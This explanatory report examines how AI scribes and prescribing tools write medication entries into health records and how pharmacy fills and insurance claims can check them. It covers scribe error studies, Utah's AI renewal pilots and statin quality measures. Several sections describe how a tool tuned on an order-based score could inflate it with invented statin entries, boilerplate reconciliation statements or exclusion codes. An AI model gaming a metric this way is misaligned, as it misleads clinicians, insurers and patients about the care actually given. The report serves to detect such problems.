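# Checking AI-written medication records against pharmacy dispensing and insurance claims data

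## The records a prescription leaves, from clinic to pharmacy to insurer

When a clinician in the United States prescribes a medicine, several organisations usually record it. The clinic's electronic health record (EHR) includes notes, medication lists and orders. The pharmacy records what it prepared, and the insurer records what it paid for. These records exist for treatment, stock-keeping and billing, but anyone who can see more than one of them can also check them against each other. If the EHR lists a statin (a drug that lowers cholesterol) for a patient, a pharmacy should normally have a record of supplying it.

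AI tools now write part of the EHR, which gives that check a new use. An AI scribe turns a recorded consultation into a draft clinical note. Other tools propose medication list entries or prepare orders for a clinician to sign. Health systems and insurers use the same entries to judge the quality of care, for example by counting how many eligible patients have a statin on record. If a developer tunes its tool to raise that count, or a clinic keeps paying for the tool because the count went up, the tool can improve the score by writing more entries, even if patients take no more statins than before. The tool does not write the pharmacy's or the insurer's records, although an order it drafts can lead to entries in both.

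### In the clinic

For example, a doctor might suggest atorvastatin, a common statin, to a 61-year-old with diabetes at a Monday appointment, at a dose of one 20 mg tablet a day. The conversation leaves no record unless someone records it. If an AI scribe is running, there is audio or a transcript until the clinic or the vendor deletes it, and no later record shows as directly what the doctor and patient discussed.

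The doctor then writes the note, or the scribe drafts it and the doctor signs. Most of the note is free text, with a date and an author attached. The plan, for example, might read "start atorvastatin 20 mg daily". The signature makes the doctor responsible for that sentence. It doesn't prove that the doctor read the sentence closely, which matters because AI drafts sometimes contain errors, and it is no evidence that a prescription exists.

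The medication list is more structured, typically with a drug, a strength, directions and a start date. Its weakness is that an entry may come from a new order, from a nurse adding a drug the patient mentioned, or from staff importing another organisation's data. So "atorvastatin 20 mg" on the list might mean that this doctor prescribed it today, that a cardiologist across town prescribed it in 2023, or that the patient took it once and nobody removed the entry.

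An order is a prescription entered in the EHR, whether or not anyone sends it to a pharmacy or fills it. The doctor, or software acting for the doctor, fills in a form with the drug, strength, directions, quantity, number of refills and usually a pharmacy, and the doctor signs it. A signed order is good evidence that somebody authorised the drug in the system, but the doctor may still cancel it soon afterwards, or print it for a patient who never takes it to a pharmacy.

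If the doctor sends the order electronically, the EHR produces a message called NewRx. *Message Examples*, from Surescripts, the company that runs a national network for electronic prescriptions, has a complete sample. The sample is for a blood pressure drug, but a statin message would have the same parts: the clinic's order number, the patient's name, birth date and address, the pharmacy, the prescriber and their national identification number, the drug with its product code, the quantity, the date written, the refills and the directions. The sample has no diagnosis. *Electronic prescribing* (2025), from the US government's health IT office (ONC), lists the federal criteria for certified EHR software. The software must be able to send a diagnosis, but that doesn't mean every message includes one.

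According to Surescripts' *NewRx*, every NewRx message gets a reply, which is a status, an error or a verification. This reply is the first response to the prescription from a computer outside the clinic. It is evidence about whether the message was delivered, but the pharmacy may not have filled the prescription yet.

### At the pharmacy counter

On Monday afternoon a pharmacy technician opens the prescription and prepares a claim, which is a request for the payer (the insurer or public programme that covers the medicine) to pay the pharmacy for a fill. Most payers hire a pharmacy benefit manager (PBM) to process drug claims.

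KFF, in *Insurance Coverage of OTC Oral Contraceptives*, describes the route a pharmacy claim takes, which is not specific to contraceptives. Pharmacy staff enter the insurance details, the drug and the prescriber's number. The pharmacy's computer sends the claim to an intermediary called a switch, which routes it to the right pharmacy benefit manager (PBM) or payer. The PBM processes the claim and returns an approval or a denial through the same switch. An approval includes the amount the pharmacy will receive and any copayment to collect from the patient. Brady (2009), in *POS Process and Rejections*, explained to Indian Health Service pharmacy staff that all this happens in real time. After a denial, someone can correct the claim and send it again. The pharmacy is paid later. The payer also gets its copy of the data later, because the PBM passes the transaction on after processing it,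 as Zhu, Belsito and colleagues (2012) note in *Data for drugs available through low-cost prescription drug programs*.

The exact fields depend on the payer. Medicare's federal agency, CMS, lists them for one programme in CMS's *NCPDP Version D Claim Billing/Claim Rebill* (2026). That programme covers GLP-1 drugs (for diabetes and weight loss), but it uses the general US standard for pharmacy claims, so a statin claim would look much the same. The pharmacy sends:

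- the patient's member number, name and date of birth;
- the pharmacy's and the prescriber's national identification numbers;
- a prescription reference number, the date written and the fill number (0 for the original, 1 for the first refill);
- the 11-digit National Drug Code, which identifies the product, and the quantity;
- the days' supply, meaning the number of days the fill should last;
- the price.

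CMS's list has no field for the clinic's order number or a diagnosis, so someone checking an EHR against these claims can't tell from a claim which EHR entry led to it or why the drug was prescribed. The claim does add the days' supply. The specimen NewRx has no field for this, so the pharmacy has to calculate it from the quantity and the directions (for the statin, 30 tablets at one a day is 30 days).

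The PBM answers either "paid", with the patient's share of the cost, or "rejected", with up to five reason codes. It can also warn of a conflict with an earlier fill and give that fill's date and quantity.

A paid claim is fairly strong evidence that the pharmacy prepared the drug. The pharmacy billed for a specific product for a named patient, and the payer agreed to pay; billing for a statin that nobody prepared would be fraud. Even cheap generics tend to produce claims. Zhu and colleagues suspect this is for convenience, since staff would have to change the payer to "cash" by hand to avoid sending one. Some patients do pay cash, though, and their purchases can be missing from the insurer's data. A claim can also be approved while the medication is still at the pharmacy.

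### Filling, collecting and swallowing

A fill is the pharmacy's record that it prepared a medicine for a patient. Surescripts' *Pharmacy Extract File Layout*, a specification for pharmacies that send their records to the company, shows what such a record can include. Besides the fields already in the claim, it lists the quantity prescribed, the quantity dispensed, a code for how the patient paid (including cash), and several dates. The "date filled" is mandatory. The "sold date", when the patient picked up the medicine or the pharmacy delivered it, is not mandatory in every record. If the pharmacy fills the statin prescription on Monday and the patient collects it on Wednesday, a full record has both dates. A record with only the Monday date doesn't show whether anyone collected the statin.

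If nobody picks up the medicine, the pharmacy puts it back into stock and should cancel the claim. This cancellation, called a reversal, goes to the payer as a separate transaction and does not by itself correct every other copy of the fill record. To remove a record from Surescripts' database, the pharmacy must resend it in a later file with the quantity set to 0. An error in any mandatory field will block the removal, according to Surescripts' *Record Reversals and Updates*. So the record of a statin that was never picked up may disappear from the insurer's data but remain for a while in another database.

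The pharmacy can also report back to the prescriber directly with a message called RxFill, which shows whether the prescription was dispensed, partly dispensed, not dispensed or returned to stock, or transferred to another pharmacy. The system can match this message to the original electronic prescription, so it seems ideal for checking medication records when it is available. ONC points out that RxFill works only if the pharmacy and the prescriber have both set up their systems for it, and an older industry paper, 1st American Systems and Services' *SCRIPT Fill Status Message for Patient Medication Compliance*, describes its use as voluntary.

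Nobody routinely records when a patient takes the medicine. In *Linking Dispense Data to Electronic Health Orders*, a tutorial from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Michaels and Pourian (2026) give the usual warning that neither claims nor dispensing data show that a patient took it. The closest available record is what the patient tells the doctor at the next appointment, which goes into a note that an AI scribe may again write.

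### One bottle, several copies

A single bottle of atorvastatin may be recorded in five places by the end of the month. One is a medication history network, a company such as Surescripts or DrFirst that collects fill and claim records and sends them to EHRs.

| Who holds the copy | How it got there |
| --- | --- |
| Pharmacy | Staff created it while preparing the medicine |
| PBM and payer | The pharmacy sent a claim; the PBM passed the data on |
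| Medication history network | The pharmacy supplied its fill record, the PBM or payer supplied the claim, or both did |
| Clinic's EHR | The EHR asked the network for the patient's history |
| State body, in some places | The pharmacy reported the fill |

Maryland is an example of the last row. CRISP, a state-designated organisation, must collect dispensing records for drugs that are not controlled substances, such as statins, and keep them for at least five years (Maryland Health Care Commission, 2026).

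Surescripts' *Medication History Load for Pharmacies Overview* explains that pharmacies using the company's hosting service send it a file every day, and that the company returns the data when a clinician asks for a patient's history. Each row in the reply is labeled "pharmacy" or "payer" to show its source. Surescripts' *Element Details* defines the "last fill date" as the day the pharmacy last processed the prescription with the payer or as a cash sale. The sold date is a separate, optional item, so a prescription that appears in the EHR as "last filled Monday" may not have been picked up yet.

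At UCSF, Michaels and Pourian explain, the EHR fetches outside records only after a triggering event such as an appointment, a refill request or a phone call, and each time it looks back over 365 days. If a patient never contacts the clinic again, the fill never reaches the EHR, even if they take the statin exactly as prescribed. Two appointments in one week may produce duplicate entries, because each one retrieves the same record. UCSF also uses two networks, which can add more copies. Grouping the rows by patient, drug, pharmacy and date removes most of the duplicates, and ONC notes that the source label and fill number are included partly to help with this.

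Even after that clean-up, agreement between the copies is weaker evidence than it seems. The pharmacy's fill record and the insurer's claim both originate with the same pharmacy staff, so an error in the days' supply will probably appear in both. Staff or software may also use the fill history imported into the EHR to update the medication list, which will then match the fills because it was copied from them. Who runs the pharmacy also matters, since some health systems own theirs.

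### Why anyone would compare them

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients who should be offered a statin. Before it installs an AI documentation tool, 700 of them have a statin prescription on record. A year later 850 do, and the clinic's score has risen from 70% to 85%. Over the same year, the number of these patients who fill a statin prescription stays at 600.

On the clinic's own figures this is a large improvement. On the pharmacy's figures nothing has happened. It would be a mistake to conclude straight away that the tool invented 150 prescriptions, because there are several ordinary ways to get these numbers:

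- Some of the 600 patients with fills had no entry before. Perhaps a cardiologist prescribed their statin, and the AI scribe picked it up when they mentioned it. The record improved and their treatment was fine all along.
- Doctors really did prescribe more statins, and the new patients did not fill them, because of the cost or out of worry about side effects.
- The new patients did fill them, but paid cash, or the data have not arrived yet.
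- New patients started while a similar number of others stopped, so the total hides the change.

The worrying explanation is that some of the 150 are false entries, meaning medication entries in the EHR that correspond to no real prescription, use or review of the medicine. This can happen without anyone intending fraud. A scribe might turn "we could think about a statin" into "started atorvastatin", and a busy doctor might sign it. If the developer or the clinic then chooses the version of the tool with the best scores, errors of this kind will tend to persist.

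The total of 600 doesn't distinguish these cases, but each patient's records sometimes can. If a patient was already taking a statin that the clinic had failed to record, there should be fills from before the entry appeared. A patient who decided against the drug may have an order, a successful NewRx and perhaps a reversal, but no record of collection. A false entry in a note or medication list may have no matching records outside the clinic. The same is true of a patient who took a paper prescription to a pharmacy outside the network and paid cash, so missing records are a reason to ask the patient or check the chart, but they don't establish that the tool made an error.

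## What AI tools write into the medication record

An AI tool can put atorvastatin into a patient's record as a sentence in a note, a line on the medication list, an order waiting for a signature, or a renewal of a prescription the patient already has. These can look similar in the chart, but they need different approvals and leave different traces at the pharmacy and the insurer.

| Entry | Who must approve it | Trace outside the EHR |
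| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence in a note | The clinician who signs the note | None |
| Line on the medication list, including "patient reports taking" | Whoever the clinic allows to update the list, often a nurse, pharmacist or doctor | None from the entry itself. A patient who really takes a prescription medicine should have earlier fills; one who buys it off the shelf usually has none |
| Order drafted for signature | A licensed prescriber | None while it is a draft. After signing and sending, a NewRx message and a reply, then a fill and usually a claim if the pharmacy prepares the medicine |
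| Renewal recommended or issued by an AI | Normally a licensed prescriber. In Utah's pilot, a physician approves every renewal in the first phase and checks only a sample later | Fills from the earlier prescription, then a new prescription at the pharmacy, usually followed by a new fill and claim |

The "patient reports taking" line is the hardest of these to check. A patient who buys low-dose aspirin at a supermarket looks the same in pharmacy records as one who has never taken it. Some quality measures count an entry like this without requiring a pharmacy fill, so adding one is also an easy way to raise a score.

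A signed order leaves far more evidence, including pharmacy fills, which can show that the order was real but not that it was what the doctor meant. Suppose the doctor says 20 mg, the tool drafts an order for 40 mg, and the doctor signs it without noticing. The pharmacy will dispense 40 mg, and the fill will match the order. If the same tool drafted the note from the same recording, the note may also list 40 mg.

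A refill uses up a supply that the prescriber has already authorised, while a renewal is a new authorisation. Normally only licensed prescribers can authorise a renewal, and pharmacists generally don't qualify (Mello, 2026, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*). When an outside company's AI handles the renewal, the usual mismatch can be reversed, because the pharmacy has a new prescription and a fill but the patient's own clinic has no matching order unless someone tells it.

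### Medication errors in drafted notes

Most research on AI scribes is about notes, and most of it counts all errors together. The type of error matters more than the total when comparing the EHR with pharmacy records. If a scribe leaves out a medicine, the pharmacy has fills with no matching EHR entry. An invented medicine appears in the EHR without any fills. A wrong dose shows up, if at all, as a mismatch in strength. A note can also list the right medicine with the wrong status, for example as started when the doctor only suggested it, or as current when the patient stopped taking it last year.

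Several studies find that most scribe errors are omissions. Biro (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, reports a test of two commercial scribes using scripts based on recordings of 11 real outpatient visits. Medical residents and researchers read the scripts aloud as doctor and patient with one of the scribes running. The residents then checked the 44 draft notes and found 127 errors in 31 of them. Omissions made up 55 of one product's 66 errors and 33 of the other's 61. The study doesn't count medication errors separately, but in one example the note said the patient was taking a drug for flare-ups, though the patient had never mentioned any flare-ups.

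One reason AI scribes omit medication information is that people don't read labels aloud. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026), ten Australian pharmacists wore camera glasses to record simulated medication histories, with the medicine packets on hand. The researchers ran one AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the video and then on the sound alone. The 100 test interviews covered 372 medicines.

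| | Video and sound | Sound only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine name correct | 98% | 80% |
| Strength and form correct | 97% | 28% |
| Dosing directions correct | 99% | 91% |
| Omissions, all fields | 10 | 358 |
| Wrong content, all fields | 36 | 52 |

The comparison probably overstates the camera's benefit, since the team had tuned its instructions to the model on video and every "patient" had the packets available. Still, a scribe that only listens is clearly poorly placed to record a tablet's strength. The camera made much less difference to wrong content, and the drop from 52 to 36 could be due to chance. Even with video, the model recorded dutasteride with tamsulosin, a combination drug for the prostate, as solifenacin with tamsulosin.

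Made-up content is rarer than omissions in most of this work, but it matters more here because it puts false entries in the record. For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), Taylor, Jost and colleagues asked 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, to rate AI drafts of their notes in the summer of 2024. The physicians rated 356 of 7,545 drafts. They reported omissions in 18% of the drafts they rated, made-up content in 11.5%, and real information that the AI scribe had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. The physicians were volunteers rating notes from their own visits, and most rated fewer than the team had asked for.

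Taylor and colleagues don't give a rate for medicines either, but many of their examples involve them. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan. Another wrongly stated that the patient was on methadone. In a third, the scribe recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Pharmacy records would help more with some of these errors than others. The patient would have no fill for the anxiety drug, which would be a useful warning. Aspirin needs no prescription, so a missing fill would be almost no evidence of an error.

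The largest collection of wrong doses and statuses comes from Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. No real patients took part. The consultations were 57 recordings of UK clinicians with actors, 45 from a US research collection, and 40 written by the team. AI models searched the notes for errors, and other AI reviewers tried to refute each one they found. In 31.3% of the notes, the reviewers failed to refute at least one error.

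Allergies and medication lists made up the largest group of errors, with 111 findings from 33 consultations. Several searches could catch the same mistake, so the team estimates that these findings represent about 47 distinct errors. In one case the clinician said to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave half that dose. Another scribe replaced a patient's ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet.

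A smaller group of errors is closer to the statin example, where "we could think about a statin" becomes a prescription. Fox and colleagues list 14 findings in which a scribe recorded an option as an issued prescription or order. In one, the clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics and the note listed both as prescribed. All 14 come from four consultations, so they show that the error happens but don't give a usable rate.

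The 31.3% also depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. Fox and colleagues reran part of the review with different instructions and reviewing models, and the share of notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. Clinicians who checked samples of the results upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors in one sitting and 12 of 12 in another, but they also judged all 13 rejected candidates in those samples to be real errors. Either the strict count is too low, or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible error. A scribe's error rate is therefore hard to use without knowing how the errors were counted.

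A Veterans Health Administration (VHA) comparison, published by Reddy and colleagues in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026, covers more products but provides less information about medicines. According to Federal Practitioner, 11 AI tools and a group of human note-takers wrote up five simulated cases, including one pharmacy consultation, and raters scored the notes on a 50-point quality scale. Fox and colleagues report that there were 18 human note-takers and 30 raters. The human notes scored higher in all ten areas, with the widest gap in a back pain case (43.8 points against 20.3). These scores don't measure how many doses were wrong. Fox and colleagues also cite an older study in which pairs of ratings on the original version of this scale barely agreed, with a correlation of 0.07.

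Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, collected comments that doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, left in a scribe app made by Abridge. Of about 390 comments related to safety, 72 (18.5%) concerned medicines, including wrong doses and incomplete instructions for tapering a drug. These comments probably undercount the medication errors in the 50,123 real visits studied, because 415 of the 470 doctors never left a comment and a doctor can correct a dose without reporting it.

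Almost all of these figures describe drafts, whereas a check against pharmacy records would test what the doctor signed. Taylor Anderson, who led an earlier study of scribes, told Federal Practitioner that there is no current research on the edited note that goes into the chart. The closest evidence is the editing data from Davis, where the median share of words changed across 960 notes was 9% and doctors left 14.9% of the notes untouched. The doctors had no complaint about 68% of the drafts they rated, so these figures don't prove careless signing. Signed notes probably contain fewer errors than drafts, but nobody has measured how many fewer.

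### Error and gaming

None of these studies tested for gaming, which happens when people choose or tune a tool by its score and end up with one fitted to whatever the score counts.

Ordinary errors can raise the score on a statin measure, lower it or leave it unchanged. For example, confusing ibuprofen with nifedipine doesn't affect the score, while leaving out a real statin lowers it. A developer who tuned a tool on the score would have a reason to fix missing statins but much less reason to fix invented ones, and mistakes about skin creams would stay as common as before.

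An uneven pattern wouldn't be conclusive, though, because a developer who works honestly to reduce omissions, the most common complaint, will also add statins to the record, and most of those entries will be correct. The clinic's score rises whether or not the entries are correct. Pharmacy fills from before an entry appeared help to show which it is.

### The Utah renewal pilot

Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has run a pilot in Utah in which an AI system goes beyond drafting and handles prescription renewals. Utah waived the legal requirements that ordinarily prevent AI programs from handling prescriptions, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

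The patient first confirms that they are in Utah, then picks a medicine from a list of their past prescriptions and answers clinical questions. If the system finds a renewal appropriate, the prescription goes to the patient's pharmacy; otherwise, the system refers the case to a physician. In the current phase, a physician must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that the company charged $4 per renewal at launch.

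The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which supervises the pilot, sets out its limits in the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Renewals last 30, 60 or 90 days, and a licensed provider must already have prescribed the medicine. The AI may not start a new medicine or change a treatment plan. The list of medicines eligible for renewal has about 190 common long-term drugs. It excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

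In phase 1, a licensed physician must review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, although some early reports described the system as working without physicians. This requirement ends after the first 250 patients according to Mello, but after the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine according to Becker's Hospital Review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in phase 2 and a random sample in phase 3.

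The state published results for the first five months in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a physician, who agreed with the referral 69% of the time and otherwise found it overly cautious. Out of every 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

- 66 where the AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed;
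- 6 where the AI recommended renewal and the physician wanted more information;
- 19 where the AI referred the case and the physician agreed;
- 9 where the AI referred the case and the physician thought it needn't have.

Doctronic's own physicians made these judgments. Fierce Healthcare also notes that the sample was small. A second physician reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because reviewing only the disagreements could only raise the agreement rate.

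A more basic problem is that the physicians were judging the information the AI had gathered. If a patient's cardiologist had stopped the drug a month earlier and the patient didn't mention it, the AI and the physician could agree and both be wrong. Physicians who hesitated wanted things such as confirmatory lab results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

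The state has begun an independent review. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical licensing board, also reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and lists third-party validation of the reported data among the improvements to the pilot. That validation matters because the company may use the results to adjust the AI. One of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that it can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians found it too cautious. This may well be sensible, but the company's own physicians produce the measure that would guide the adjustment. The state's office said it was in no hurry for the AI to become less cautious.

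After about three months, the office reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm typical users. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, since most outcome measures belong to later phases. The agreement figures don't show whether patients collected the renewed medicines.

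### What a fill history leaves out

In April the licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, partly because a renewal can require a fresh look at doses, side effects and interactions. Other critics objected that the AI had no full patient record to work from. The state's memorandum of 6 May takes up that objection by comparing an EHR with a Surescripts fill record. The office lists several things that an EHR may contain and a fill record does not reliably show:

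- laboratory results, such as kidney function for a patient on metformin;
- blood pressure and heart rate over time;
- new diagnoses, or a pregnancy;
- allergies and bad reactions, including a reaction to a single dose;
- notes from a recent visit at which a doctor stopped or changed the medicine;
- a clinician's own concerns, for example that the patient is passing the medicine on to others.

The recent visit is the most awkward item for anyone comparing records. The office points out that a prescription can still look active in dispensing data after a doctor has stopped it. If an AI renews the prescription on that basis and the patient collects it, the prescription, the fill and the claim will all agree. Only the doctor's note, which is correct, will disagree. So a mismatch doesn't always mean the EHR is wrong.

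The office decided against requiring access to an EHR, or a telehealth appointment, before any renewal, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and might lose access to renewals. It also argued that the pilot shouldn't face a stricter standard than existing practice, in which Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill from the dispensing record and telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions for patients whose records they can't see. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free appointment, and that the company write down the reason if they decline.

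The comparison with emergency refills is weaker than it looks, as the office partly concedes. A pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to them face to face, and changes over time matter most in long-term illness. The office mainly answers that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which an EHR would matter most. Yet the same memorandum calls for laboratory results on file for three drugs that were on the list: the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also recommends removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and related medicines. These precautions are reasonable, but they suggest that the original list included some drugs that need monitoring.

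### Changes since May 2026

Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic's pilot was still in phase 1 about seven months after it began. One drug has been removed from the list according to the state's slides, but two according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

On 5 October the state announced three more clinical pilots, two of which involve medicines. In one, August AI will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults. Prescribers will review renewals before patients receive them, and will switch to reviewing them afterwards only in later phases. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the system compares each request with Surescripts data and screens for interactions and gaps. Because the AI uses the fill history to make its decision, that history is a poor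 independent test of the decision.

The other company, Nolla Health, goes beyond renewals. Its AI scans a patient's face, scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels, so there may be no earlier prescription or fill to compare with. According to HealthDay, the first 100 patients get a prescription only after a physician has checked it. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions straight to the pharmacy and a physician looks at them weekly. After that, monthly spot-checks cover at least 10%. Nolla's chief executive has said each prescription will still carry a clinician's name, even though no person writes it. If the pharmacy bills an insurer, the prescriber's number on the claim could belong to someone who never saw the request.

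## Quality measures that count an order and quality measures that count a fill

Whether an AI-written entry can change a quality score depends on what evidence the measure accepts. Order-based measures require only an entry in the EHR, such as an order or a line on the medication list, while fill-based measures require a dispensing record or a claim. The United States has both kinds of measures for statins, and they are similar enough to compare.

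### The two statin measures

CMS maintains the order-based measure, CMS347. EHR software calculates it from coded fields, and clinicians can report it under MIPS, a programme that adjusts their Medicare payments based on their scores. The fill-based measure, SPC-E, is part of HEDIS, a set of measures that health plans report to the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a non-profit that rates the plans. Both measures include patients with ASCVD, disease caused by fatty deposits in the arteries, such as heart attacks and many strokes.

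The table compares the 2026 versions. The CMS347 column comes from the eCQI Resource Center's *Statin Therapy for the Prevention and Treatment of Cardiovascular Disease*. The SPC-E column comes from NCQA's *Proposed Changes to Existing Measures for HEDIS MY 2026*, with the age limit corrected. NCQA had proposed raising the limit to 85 but dropped the idea, according to its *HEDIS Measurement Year 2026 Post-Public Comment Summary Report* (2025).

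| | CMS347 | SPC-E |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who gets the score | Clinicians | Health plans |
| Denominator | Patients with a visit in the year and any of: ASCVD; very high LDL cholesterol (190 mg/dL or more) or inherited high cholesterol, at ages 20–75; diabetes, at 40–75; a 10-year risk score of 20% or more, at 40–75 | Members aged 21–75 with ASCVD who were enrolled this year and last, apart from short gaps, and had pharmacy cover this year |
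| Evidence of ASCVD | A diagnosis or procedure in the EHR | A heart attack or artery procedure the year before, or two diagnoses on different dates in the two years |
| Numerator | A statin order in the year, or a statin on the active medication list | At least one dispensing event in the year |
| Dose | Any | Moderate or high intensity |
| Adherence | Not calculated | A second rate, for members with a statin available on at least 80% of days |

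The CMS347 numerator is easy to satisfy. Healthmonix's *CMS347 v9.0.000 QDM* (2025), a vendor's copy of the measure's code, accepts either a statin order dated within the year or a statin on the medication list whose active period overlaps the year. Neither test involves a reply from a pharmacy. The order doesn't have to come from a visit, and free samples count if someone puts them on the list. A prescription from 2023 that nobody removed from the list may still count in 2026.

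The two scores aren't directly comparable because their denominators differ. An 80-year-old with a stent is in CMS347 but too old for SPC-E, and a 50-year-old whose only risk is diabetes is counted in a separate HEDIS measure, SPD-E. If a clinic scores 85% on CMS347 and its main insurer scores 70% on SPC-E, the 15-point gap is not an estimate of false entries. Interpreting the gap would require comparing orders and fills for the same patients.

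### How a drafted entry moves each score

Suppose the 61-year-old with diabetes from the earlier example also had a heart attack last year, which puts him in both measures. At this year's appointment the doctor says "we could think about a statin", but they don't discuss it further.

| What happens next | CMS347 | SPC-E |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The scribe writes "started atorvastatin 20 mg" and the doctor signs the note | No change | No change |
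| Staff or software copy the drug from the note to the medication list | The patient now counts as treated | No change |
| A tool drafts an order and the doctor signs it | The patient counts as treated, with or without the list entry | No change |
| The pharmacy fills the prescription and bills the plan | No further change | The patient now counts as treated |
| The patient never collects it and the pharmacy reverses the claim | Still counts as treated | Should no longer count |

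The scribe's mistake affects neither score while it stays in the free text. It affects CMS347 once it reaches a coded field, and an entry on the medication list counts the same as a signed order. The list entry is also easier to get because it doesn't need a prescriber's signature. A developer who tuned a tool on CMS347 would therefore have little reason to prefer orders, even though orders, unlike list entries, lead to a pharmacy.

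SPC-E is harder to change because a pharmacy and usually the patient must act first. A tool can still raise it by drafting orders for patients who don't need them, and refill programmes can add fills that have little to do with the doctor's decision.

### Clinical data in a fill-based measure

SPC-E's numerator is a dispensing event, but some of the evidence for that event could originate in an EHR. In 2026 NCQA moved the measure to Electronic Clinical Data Systems (ECDS) reporting, which lets plans use EHRs, health information exchanges and registries as well as claims, according to NCQA's *Understanding ECDS Reporting*. The draft specification has one rule for plans that combine pharmacy drug codes with clinical ones, and another for plans that use supplementary data to show that a patient received a statin.

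Insurers may be stricter in practice. UnitedHealthcare's *Statin Therapy for Patients With Cardiovascular Disease (SPC-E)* (2025) tells clinicians that the company's Medicare members must use their insurance card, and that cash purchases, discount programmes and samples won't count. The guide lets practices upload documents to close gaps in the measure, but doesn't specify which documents the company accepts.

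NCQA's *Digital Transition Webinar* (2025) reported on sixteen ECDS measures for 2024, before SPC-E joined them. Plans were relying more on EHRs and other non-claims sources, and those that did generally scored better than plans that used claims alone. This could be because claims miss real care or because EHRs include care that patients never received, and the comparison can't separate the two. Anyone using SPC-E as an outside check should ask the plan which source supplied the evidence for each patient.

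### Measures that need only documentation

Some measures require only a record that someone looked at the medication list, with no order or fill. Medication Reconciliation Post-Discharge counts the recently discharged hospital patients for whom someone compared the discharge medicines with the clinic's list within 30 days. Care for Older Adults – Medication Review counts a yearly review. Documentation of Current Medications in the Medical Record, a Medicare measure for clinicians, requires the clinician to attest to having recorded the patient's current medicines at the visit.

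Measures that count documented medication reconciliation are the easiest for a drafting tool to influence. If an AI scribe adds "discharge medications reconciled" to every note after a hospital stay and the doctor signs, the clinic has the documentation it needs, even if nobody compared the medication lists. Reconciliation itself produces no drug order or claim to check the note against. Pharmacy records can only show that a list was wrong, for example if it leaves out a blood thinner that the patient collected the day after discharge. An accurate list doesn't prove that anyone reviewed it, because software may have imported it.

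The Medicare Star Ratings, which score private Medicare plans from one to five stars, still include several of these measures. CMS's *2026 Star Ratings Measures and Weights* lists both the reconciliation measure and the medication review, each with a weight of 1 (measures of outcomes such as blood pressure control mostly have a weight of 3). CMS is removing the reconciliation measure and the completion rate for comprehensive medication reviews from the 2027 ratings, according to a summary by the Pharmacy Quality Alliance (PQA, 2026), which develops measures of medication use. CMS plans to bring the completion rate back in 2029.

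The removal changes less than it seems to because another measure that covers reconciliation after discharge, Transitions of Care, is not being removed in 2027. NCQA's *Proposed 2026 Health Plan Ratings Measure List* (2024) lists reconciliation as one of the four parts of Transitions of Care. According to the vendor Cotiviti, NCQA has delayed the replacements for Transitions of Care and Care for Older Adults until 2028 and will retire the current versions in 2029.

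Medicare is also dropping a measure that counts fills, the statin measure for cardiovascular disease, from the Star Ratings starting with the 2028 ratings, PQA reports. CMS will still publish the results on a separate page, but they won't affect the stars. NCQA's *2027 Health Plan Ratings Required HEDIS and CAHPS Measures* (2026) confirms that NCQA still uses both SPC-E rates in its own ratings.

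### Exclusion codes

Counting fills in the numerator doesn't prevent errors in the denominator. SPC-E leaves out any member diagnosed with muscle pain during the year, because statins can cause it. The exclusion applies even if the doctor doesn't attribute the pain to a statin or the patient has never taken one. UnitedHealthcare's code list even includes M79.11, which is for pain in the chewing muscles.

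An AI tool could affect the score through this route as follows:

1. A patient with heart disease and no statin mentions that his legs ache after a weekend of gardening.
2. The scribe writes "myalgia" (muscle pain) in the assessment.
3. A coding tool suggests M79.18, the code for muscle pain at other sites, and the doctor accepts it.
4. The clinic sends the insurer a claim for the visit, with the code attached.
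5. The plan removes the patient from the denominator for the year.

No pharmacy is involved. The diagnosis can count even if the insurer refuses to pay for the visit, because NCQA tells plans in its draft to include denied claims.

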